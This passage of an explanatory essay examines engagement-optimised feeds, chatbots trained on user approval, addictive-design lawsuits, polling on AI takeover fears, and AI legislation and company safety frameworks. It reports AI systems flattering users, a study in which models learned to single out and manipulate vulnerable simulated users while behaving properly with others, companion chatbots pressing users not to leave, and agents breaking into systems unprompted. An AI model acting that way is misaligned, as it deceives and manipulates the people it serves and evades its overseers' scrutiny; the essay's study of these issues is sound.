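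Platforms also differ in the content they have to promote. X was full of politics, and its ranking favoured conservative posts. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of political posts in the ranked feed and 5.4 per cent in the unranked one. That fits Epstein's finding that the ranking promotes what people disagree with. But this result comes from X in 2023, and a feed full of recipes or family photos might have no such effect.

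All these experiments probably underestimate the effects, because they change one person's feed while everybody else's stays the same. If a platform changed its ranking for all its users, people who write for an audience would learn what now gets noticed and write differently, and no experiment on a few thousand volunteers can measure that.

The results also bear on whether platforms have to choose between money and calmer feeds. The new rankings in Stray and colleagues' experiment cut time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but raised it on X by 0.32, for a net loss of about 15 seconds a day across the three platforms. Stray says the team does not know why X was different. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, guesses that X had made its users so angry that a calmer feed was a relief. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the calmer feeds.

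### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers can train chatbots on signals similar to those that feeds use to rank posts. People rate a model's answers, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and training makes answers like the popular ones more common. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a weak business plan, and an honest answer would please 600 of them while a flattering one would please 650. Training on those ratings will push the model towards flattery, even though nobody asked for it.

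In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that praised users and agreed with them so freely that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, partly because the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it.

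A chatbot that manipulates only some of its users is harder to catch than one that flatters everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show that any chatbot on sale does the same. But the result is close to Tufekci's example of the Las Vegas tickets, in which software singles out vulnerable people because doing so is profitable.

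Makers of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have the most obvious reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 occasions on which people said goodbye to such a chatbot. In roughly two out of five, the chatbot answered with an emotional appeal. It might complain that the user was leaving too soon, or mention a photograph they hadn't seen yet. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies led to up to 14 times as much further conversation as an ordinary farewell.

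People in those experiments stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The replies are a clearer case of manipulation than anything in the feed experiments, because they work by bypassing a decision the person has already made to leave. They may also be bad for business, because they made people more inclined to give up the app.

Liesl Yearsley ran the chatbot company Cognea from 2007 to 2014, when the software was much simpler than today's. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, Yearsley recalls that Cognea's chatbots could double a client's sales, or get people who had been spending a few seconds with them to stay for an hour or more a day. These are recollections, with no data to check them against. Yearsley found the results troubling enough to add rules meant to steer users towards better behaviour.

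### Addictive design in court

Courts have started to treat engagement optimisation as a possible product defect. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She testified that she was on social media all day as a child and became anxious and depressed at ten. The jurors voted 10 to 2 that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations were a design defect, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction*. They awarded her $6 million, of which Meta was to pay 70 per cent.

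Both companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and the head of Instagram told the court that problematic use is real but differs from clinical addiction. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported.

Six million dollars is very little to either company, but Kaley's case was the first to be tried of more than 2,000 in California. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with her before the trial. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. Another trial of Meta began in August, with as much as $1 trillion at stake, according to Hutchinson (2026),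 in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*

In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, broke EU law. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. The next month the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they protect children.

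The Los Angeles verdict is consistent with the feed experiments, in which neither Stray and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found any effect on well-being. Those experiments changed how posts were chosen for adults who kept using the platforms, and the feed could scroll endlessly however the posts were chosen. Kaley's case was about a child and the scrolling itself. A jury also decides whether a product harmed one person, which it may have done even if the average user is unaffected.

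### Is the company manipulating anyone?

The case for saying yes starts with the fact that people at the company choose what the system optimizes for. Staff at X decided how much a reply should count, and they later raised its weight for posts between people who follow each other. They can measure what each change does, and the company profits when people stay. On this view, it hardly matters that no engineer picked the particular angry post that kept somebody up until two in the morning, because the engineers built the system to keep people up and it did.

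The argument that they do not is that manipulation normally involves intent. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, so a model learns from people's past behaviour what they will react to. Nobody there wrote a rule that favours anger. Yearsley, who criticises the industry's incentives, thinks that the big technology companies "do not have bad intentions" and are responding to market pressure. Users also choose what to click, and in Milli and colleagues' study they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall.

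X's conservative tilt shows how hard it is to infer intentions from results. Elon Musk's ownership may not explain the tilt. He had owned the platform for more than six months when Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment, but an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before he bought it. The tilt may come from what users react to, from the company's decisions or from both.

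If manipulation means influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement, a feed or a chatbot can manipulate somebody without anyone intending it. How much the company is to blame is a separate question that depends on what it knows. For example, a supermarket chain might pay its branch managers according to how many sweets they sell, and one of them might move the rack down to the height of a four-year-old. At first, head office has only set a target. Once parents have complained and head office has seen the sales figures, it is choosing to leave the rack there.

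OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days of seeing what it did. Platforms have known for years that ranking for engagement promotes hostile posts, and the experiments on X and Bluesky suggest that they could reduce the hostility without losing many users. A platform that keeps its ranking weights has accepted the effect, even if it never wanted it. The Los Angeles jury seems to have reasoned in a similar way. Half of its award was punitive, which required the jurors to find "malice, oppression, or fraud". In California, malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so they did not have to believe that anybody at Meta or YouTube wanted to make Kaley ill.

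When companies optimise for engagement, people set the goal but software finds the means, which is why some people who worry about a takeover cite feeds as an early case of a machine pursuing the wrong goal. This also changes the remedy, since a platform can close a troll farm's accounts once it finds them, but to make its own feed less hostile it has to change the weights it uses to rank posts.

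## Does hearing about AI takeover make people worry less about present harms?

Platforms have more reason to change those weights if the public objects to the harm, so it would matter if fear of an AI takeover made people care less about that harm. The evidence suggests that it usually doesn't. In three large experiments, headlines about existential risk made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them take present harms less seriously. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, polls found that most Americans worried that AI might threaten human survival, and that a larger share worried about what people would do with AI. But that summer almost nobody had named AI as the country's biggest problem, so there was little public attention for one danger to draw away from the other.

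### Five headlines and a questionnaire

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran their experiments online between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. In each study, three groups read five headlines with short opening passages. One group's headlines were about AI's existential risks, another's were about its immediate risks and the third's were about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that no topic's headlines would be more sensational than another's.

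Participants then rated AI's risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated capability, meaning how likely they thought it was that AI would cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question combined likelihood and impact. Someone might give deepfakes a high score because they are common, or because a single one could swing an election. So in Study 2, participants separately rated likelihood (whether an outcome would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

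The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read the existential headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
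| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before they ran the studies. At the usual threshold of 0.05, that many tests would produce three or four false positives on average if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P values account for the number of tests.

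Six of the seven results for present harms are positive, but only one of them is statistically significant after adjustment. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more likely to believe that AI could also do ordinary harm.

The seventh result, from Study 2, needs an explanation. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted P value just missed the threshold, but 0.051 is about as good evidence as 0.049. Reading about existential risk may have distracted people from present harms. Present harms may also have seemed smaller by comparison, without any lasting loss of concern about them. In the same study, these readers rated present harms as more likely, though that difference could easily be chance.

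Study 3 did not find the fall again. Its P value before adjustment implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a fall of up to about 0.2 points is still possible, but one of 0.42 is not. Study 3 had no British participants, and everyone in it rated every statement, whereas each person in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind, picked at random. Either difference might have affected the result, but the simplest explanation is that at least part of the fall in Study 2 was due to chance.

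The impact ratings are also odd because participants in Study 3 rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if one happened, about the same as the impact of present harms such as misinformation, and about the same as the impact of AI's benefits. The same participants sensibly thought existential risks were less likely than present harms and that AI was less capable of causing them, but they probably weren't using the impact scale as its designers intended.

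### What the experiments leave open

Each participant read five headlines in one sitting and answered questions straight away. This is a fair test of whether a scary headline stops people thinking about deepfakes for a few minutes. It can't show the effect of months of such headlines, or whether a newspaper that runs them drops other stories to make room.

The average for present harms also combined worries about several things, including biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. If takeover headlines made people worry less about manipulation and more about their jobs, that average might not change.

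The most serious limit of this evidence as a test of the distraction claim is that people rated each danger separately. A voter can rate both takeover and deepfakes 8 out of 10 but have time to ask a candidate about only one of them, and the critics' argument is about which one the voter picks. Hoes and Gilardi did collect some answers that come closer to a choice. They asked participants to rank the risks, whether they would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, and, in Study 2, whether they supported AI policies. But the article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact. These are also beliefs about how AI will turn out, which are not quite the same as worry, since someone can be certain that deepfakes will spread without worrying about it.

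### What people searched for in 2023

An earlier attempt to test the distraction claim used real-world records instead of an experiment. In late 2023, after the pause letter and the statement on extinction had made AI takeover a mainstream subject, an AI governance researcher looked for signs that present harms were getting less attention. The researcher admitted to being professionally closer to people worried about existential risk than to their critics.

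There were five kinds of evidence: new government policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of people who campaign on present harms, grants to their organisations, and the history of environmentalism. Policies and grants showed no obvious sign of distraction from present harms. The campaigners, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained followers faster during and after the burst of publicity about extinction from AI than before it. The history of environmentalism was inconclusive about whether climate change had distracted people from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, because rich countries had brought their air pollution under control before they started to worry about the climate.

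The researcher analysed the search data most carefully. ChatGPT led people to look up AI topics of all kinds, so searches for existential risk and for algorithmic bias could rise together even if interest in one reduced interest in the other. The researcher therefore modelled general interest in AI as a cause of both and estimated the relationship that remained after removing its effect. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk then went with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Bender and 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other estimates were too close to zero to mean much.

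Two of the estimated effects were negative. Searches for copyright and "AI ethics" rose after the publicity, by 1.3 and 1.0 standard deviations, but the model's estimates suggest they would have risen by 0.3 and 0.1 more without it. The margin of error for both reductions excluded zero. The larger reduction was for copyright, which is a poor measure of concern about AI because many people search for it for unrelated reasons.

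The researcher did not put much weight on any of this, conceding in the post that the model was inaccurate, because other causes could affect both kinds of search, and that each of the five strands was weak on its own. The researcher ended by suggesting that the dispute was a mistake and that people would do better to argue about how large the risks are. The findings are also hard to apply to manipulation, because the search topics were algorithmic bias, AI ethics, autonomous weapons, copyright, and the names of campaigners and their organisations, and did not include deepfakes, disinformation or targeted advertising.

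### Worry before and after September 2026

Many Americans were afraid that AI would end humanity well before Coxon said it might. In 2023, YouGov found 46 per cent very or somewhat concerned about it. YouGov (2025) put the figure at 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June. Over the same three months, the share who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 per cent, and worries about dependence on technology and the loss of face-to-face contact also rose by five points each. If these fears competed, at least one should have fallen. However, the changes are only a little larger than the poll's margin of error of about four points, and a more negative view of AI in general could have increased all of these fears and hidden some competition between them.

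The share of people who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of voters thought in early June that AI was likely to cause human extinction. In the week after Coxon's post, a Politico poll of 2,064 adults found that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Those groups total 63 per cent. Similarly, the data scientist David Shor, quoted in The Nation, said that 64 per cent of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned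 about such a threat.

June's 27 per cent and September's 73 per cent measure different things, so they don't show that fear nearly tripled over the summer. The June figure is for people who expect extinction, while the September figure is for people who are somewhat concerned that a future system could threaten survival. In October, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post asked whether there was a "high risk" of extinction, and the figure was lower again, at 33 per cent, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

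Comparing answers within a single poll is safer because the same people used the same scale. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* includes two such answers from about six months before Coxon's post, and YouGov asked about technology in general in March 2026.

| Poll | Takeover or extinction | Nearest question about manipulation or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2025: very concerned | AI ending the human race, 16% | Misleading deepfakes, 63% |
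| Fox News, March 2026: extremely or very concerned | AI taking control of humans, 52% | AI eroding trust in news and social media, 80% |
| YouGov, March 2026: very or somewhat concerned | A technology ending the human race, 41% | Technology's effect on misinformation, 84% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026: more concerned about this one | AI agents harming humanity on their own, 33% | People using AI to harm humanity, 52% |
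| ABC News and Washington Post, October 2026: high risk | Human extinction, 33% | People losing the ability to decide without AI, 62% |

The present danger scores higher in every row, both before and after September. The questions differ too much for the size of the gap to be compared across rows. The right-hand column also mixes different kinds of harm. Losing the ability to make decisions without AI is closer to dependence than to manipulation, and someone who fears people misusing AI may be thinking of a home-made virus.

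Quinnipiac's question is the most useful of these because respondents had to choose, which they did not in Hoes and Gilardi's ratings. Three weeks after the most widely read takeover warning up to then, Americans still picked human misuse by 52 per cent to 33. In a mid-September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Without answers to the same question from August, nobody can say whether the lead had shrunk.

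Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, so the alarm of September had not much changed how people felt about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026. Since 2023 concern had risen by ten points among Democrats and fallen by ten among Republicans, making Democrats the more concerned party.

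This swap offers a rough test of the distraction claim. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry has risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed. If that fear displaced others, liberals should have become less worried about present harms. Yet an Associated Press poll described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* found that about two-thirds of Democrats are now extremely or very concerned about what AI will do to the environment, up from about half in 2025. Liberals and Democrats are not quite the same people, party politics may be pushing both worries up, and environmental harm isn't manipulation. Still, both worries rose in roughly the same group.

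### Worried, but about other things first

People report high concern about AI when pollsters ask about it, but they rank it very low against other issues. Pollsters call this ranking salience and distinguish it from concern.

Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In July 2026 less than 0.5 per cent named the advance of computers or technology, and the figure had not been above 1 per cent all year. Some of those people were presumably worried about data centres near their homes. In The Argument's June poll, which let people choose two issues, 6 per cent chose AI.

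In June 2026, most of the 6 per cent of voters who put AI among their top two issues don't seem to have expected it to kill them. In The Argument's figures, 27 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely, and 25 per cent thought it likely but didn't put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and ranked AI that highly, so the other 4 per cent must have chosen it for other reasons. These numbers are small and rounded, so the true split could be a good deal closer to even.

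Those polls came before Coxon's post, and salience may have risen since. The nearest later figures are from Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). Between 28 September and 4 October, when AI was widely covered in the news, half of Americans were very concerned about its role in the economy. Slightly fewer were very concerned about people being unable to find work (48 per cent), but many more were very concerned about energy prices (74 per cent), food (73 per cent), healthcare (69 per cent) and housing (66 per cent). Pew asked about each item separately, so these figures also measure concern, and AI might have ranked further behind if respondents had been made to choose.

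The low salience of technology weakens the claim that fear of takeover distracts the public from manipulation. If one voter in 200 thinks of technology when asked about the country's problems, takeover can't be taking much attention from manipulation, because there is little to take. The price of petrol competes with both for attention far more than they compete with each other. Critics could answer that a small amount of attention is easily used up, since a voter who thinks about AI for ten minutes a month might spend all ten on Coxon.

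Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks voters treat AI's dangers as theoretical until they see the effects in their own lives. If he is right, manipulation should eventually worry voters more than a takeover, which no one has experienced, because many people will know someone whose grandmother sent money to a scammer using a cloned voice.

### What gets into the news

The opposite happened in September 2026, when Coxon's prediction reached a huge audience overnight, while the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had drawn few headlines. People who follow the field estimate that coverage differed by orders of magnitude, though this is an impression rather than a count of articles.

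The editors' choice is easy to understand. Hacks are in the news every day, and these had done no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is more frightening than a stolen password, and the warning came from a man who had just quit one of the companies.

The greater attention to Coxon's prediction than to the real break-ins doesn't fit the distraction claim well. The break-ins had already attracted little attention weeks before he posted anything, so his prediction can't have been the reason. They were also real cases of AI agents doing what nobody had told them to do, which makes them evidence for the people who fear a takeover. To show that Coxon's prediction reduced coverage of manipulation, somebody would have to count the stories about deepfakes, scams and fake accounts before and after 8 September.

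In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to identify and categorize the harms in English-language news stories from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 12,385 articles that described at least one harm. An article could count towards several categories.

Of the American articles, 31 per cent covered malicious use of AI, a category that includes disinformation, targeted manipulation and cyberattacks. About 20 per cent covered misinformation, a separate category, and about the same share covered failures of AI safety. The safety category would include takeover, but it also includes lesser problems, such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so takeover's own share must have been smaller. The most common subject, at 37 per cent, was economic and environmental damage. British and Australian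 outlets covered malicious use more often than American ones, at 38 and 39 per cent.

Takeover did not dominate coverage even though the period includes the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. But Allaham and colleagues report totals for the whole period, which can't show whether stories about manipulation dipped that spring. They could also download only about 18 per cent of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so much of the subscription press is missing. Malicious use is also a broad category. It includes complaints that the government might misuse its power to "make AI woke", which appeared in some articles from right-leaning American outlets. Those outlets covered malicious use most, in 43 per cent of their articles.

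The least-covered subject was people relying too much on AI or losing their independence to it, which only about 8 per cent of articles in the average country dealt with. This is the closest category to the companion chatbots that make it hard for users to end a conversation. Coverage of takeover is unlikely to explain the low figure, since every other category got more coverage than this one too.

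### What the experts put first

Experts might be easier to distract than the public, because they read about takeover all the time and many depend on grants. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their minds.

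Each expert picked the three risks that worried them most for the next five years. If they had picked at random, 12.5 per cent would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the concentration of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). The loss of a shared reality and AI with dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6 per cent. AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, the risk closest to a takeover, was not in the top five.

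Disinformation was still on the experts' list after nearly three years of public argument about extinction. More than three-quarters of them left it out of their top three, but the same was true of nearly every risk, and none was chosen by as many as 30 per cent. The survey was conducted once, before Coxon's warning, and it can't show how disinformation would have ranked if nobody had talked about takeover.

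The order changed when Saeri and colleagues asked how bad the harm would be, with experts rating only the risks they knew about. Dangerous capabilities tied for first place, disinformation and influence fell out of the top five, and false information that AI spreads by accident came fifth. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies carried on as they were. They gave accidental false information a 12.8 per cent chance. The two lists may differ because experts worry about disinformation when they see so much of it, or because a scale based on deaths and financial losses misses some of its harm.

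The categories overlap as well. Saeri and colleagues defined dangerous capabilities to include deception, persuasion, manipulation, weapons design and hacking, whether the AI is following a criminal's orders or its own mistaken goals. An expert who chose that category may have been worried about a takeover, about manipulation, or about an AI that manipulates people in order to take over.

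## Has talk of takeover drawn laws, money or company effort away from manipulation?

Legislators, companies and funders can turn away from manipulation even while voters and experts still worry about it. So far there is little sign that legislators have dropped a law on manipulation to work on takeover. American work on online influence lost much of its money and staff, but mainly because politicians accused it of censorship. The distraction claim has more support in the newest bills in Congress, which are mostly about the most powerful models, and at OpenAI, which in 2025 took persuasion off the list of dangers that could stop it releasing a model.

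### Laws already passed

| | Catastrophe and the most powerful models | Manipulation and related harms |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | Safety duties for makers of the most capable models | Ban on harmful manipulative techniques |
| California, 2024 | Bill vetoed | Election deepfake laws signed, two of them later struck down |
| California, 2025 | Law on safety plans and incident reports | Law on companion chatbots signed, stricter bill for children vetoed |
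| US Congress, January 2025 to summer 2026 | Nothing passed | Law against sexual deepfakes |

Critics who say talk of takeover distracts lawmakers from manipulation will find the European case the hardest to explain. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed banning AI systems that harm people by influencing them subliminally. Negotiators widened the ban to cover other manipulative and deceptive techniques before they agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. In the same negotiations, they added safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

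The ban took effect in February 2025 and applies only if a technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Distorting people's behavior can be the system's purpose or merely its effect. The ban would probably cover a chatbot that talks a depressed man out of taking his medicine, but not a feed that leaves its users slightly angrier at the other party.

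In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show they are meeting their safety duties. Signatories have to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model (which includes takeover), and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

California's legislators also worked on both. In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed a milder version of the catastrophic-risk bill he had vetoed a year earlier. It requires large developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and report serious incidents to the state. Two weeks later he signed a law on companion chatbots. Their makers must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If a company knows a user is a child, its chatbot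 must suggest a break at least every three hours.

Legislators weakened the companion law before passing it by removing a rule that would have stopped companies from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep people coming back. On the day Newsom signed the law, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children off companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways, such as by encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. Technology trade groups had fought it, so industry opposition is a more obvious cause of its defeat than fear of a takeover.

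The courts were a separate obstacle for the deepfake laws of 2024. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of them, one because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post, and the other because it restricted free speech. A law against deceiving voters has to define deception, and American judges are wary of letting a government do that. Making a company report a model that has escaped its control does not require lawmakers to define deception.

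State legislatures don't seem to have had to choose between AI's dangers either. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 state bills on AI in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. Almost 150 became law, on subjects including deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue systems. As the total grew, legislatures could take up more bills on every danger, though we can't tell from these counts how many there would have been on manipulation without the talk of takeover.

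### What Congress is working on

According to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, the current Congress had passed only one AI law by the summer of 2026, which made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes and "revenge porn". That law addresses a present harm but has little to do with manipulation, since such pictures hurt the person shown in them even when nobody is deceived.

In July, the Senate commerce committee put off work on frontier AI, a term for the most capable models, and planned to spend September on children's online safety instead. Members couldn't agree on a package of AI bills, which might have included one on catastrophic risk, so the chairman, Ted Cruz, postponed it. The committee hadn't judged that children mattered more, but the change in its schedule was the opposite of the distraction that critics of takeover talk describe.

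Coxon's resignation that September changed what lawmakers wanted to hear about. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said he had arranged to meet one representative in Washington and about six members came, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Voters' concerns also shifted, though less. David Shor found that AI had gained as much salience in a week as in the whole previous year, which put it 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

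Bills from that month suggest that lawmakers were interested in keeping AI under control. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists one that would make companies keep a way to shut their models down, another that would have a government agency write guidelines for controlling AI agents, and a third that would ban superintelligence. A journalist answering a question about doomsday would naturally pick bills about it, so the list is poor evidence of what else Congress was considering.

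The three serious bills under discussion in early December are better evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast a model's abilities grow.

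Hashim and colleagues describe these bills as covering dangerous models, with no special provision for manipulation. A regulator with the power to evaluate models could test how well they manipulate people, as the European code requires, but the bills as described would not require it to. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. That could help someone whose computer an AI agent had broken into, but it might not help a lonely teenager whose chatbot pressed him to stay when he tried to say goodbye, because a user is arguably not a third party.

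Critics complain, with some truth, that the bills with industry support aim at the worst outcomes and neglect everyday harms. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) described it in *AI #191* as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker.

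But industry support doesn't explain all three bills. A company looking for easy rules would be unlikely to ask for government evaluators in its offices or a limit on how fast its models could improve. The complaint also assumes that Congress would otherwise have spent the time on everyday harms. Eleven other AI bills, on subjects such as research funding and teacher training, cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. That month, Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* called it unlikely that any AI law would pass before the new year. Congress has been slow with nearly everything to do with AI, and a bill on political deepfakes might have been delayed too.

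One proposed deal on catastrophic risk threatened to weaken protection against deception. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, in *The Flood*, it offered a national version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI and in exchange would have overridden many other state laws, as the industry had long wanted. For three years, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build models, though not how people use them. Trahan's office said this would override parts of California's law on watermarking AI content, which is supposed to help people recognise machine-made video.

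If that bargain had gone through, Californians would have given up some protection against deception in exchange for rules on catastrophe. It is the closest thing in the American record to the trade that critics fear. But the industry, not the people worried about takeover, wanted the state laws gone. By December the politics had changed, and none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift.

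### What the companies changed

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls it clearly false that AI companies talk about extinction to distract people from nearer harms. The companies' heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. This is a good answer to the charge of plotting, but a company has a limited number of safety staff, and fear of extinction can take them off other work just as easily when it is sincere.

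OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, from December 2023, covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act autonomously. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical on each of these risks, and could not release a model that still rated high after the company had added safeguards. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low on every risk except persuasion, where the model's writing narrowly reached medium.

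On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under the new rules, OpenAI sets a threshold for a danger only if it passes several tests, including that the harm be measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns and investigating influence operations.

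The distraction claim fits this decision fairly well, because OpenAI dropped the danger most relevant to manipulation by applying a standard designed for catastrophes. But OpenAI also demoted some of the dangers closest to a takeover. It moved a model's ability to act on its own for long periods, and to copy itself, to a list of subjects for further research, while keeping full thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The demotions make it less likely that OpenAI was moving effort from manipulation to takeover.

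Ten days after the change, OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The old framework would probably have let the update through too. OpenAI's persuasion tests had measured such things as how well a model argued with people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their opinions. A chatbot can hold someone's attention for hours with compliments without winning an argument. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as possible reasons to delay a release.

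Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The same revision added provisions for models that might stop their operators from correcting them or switching them off. That November, DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation threshold. Two leading companies with the same worries about catastrophe made opposite decisions about manipulation within six months, which suggests that worrying about takeover doesn't determine how a company treats manipulation.

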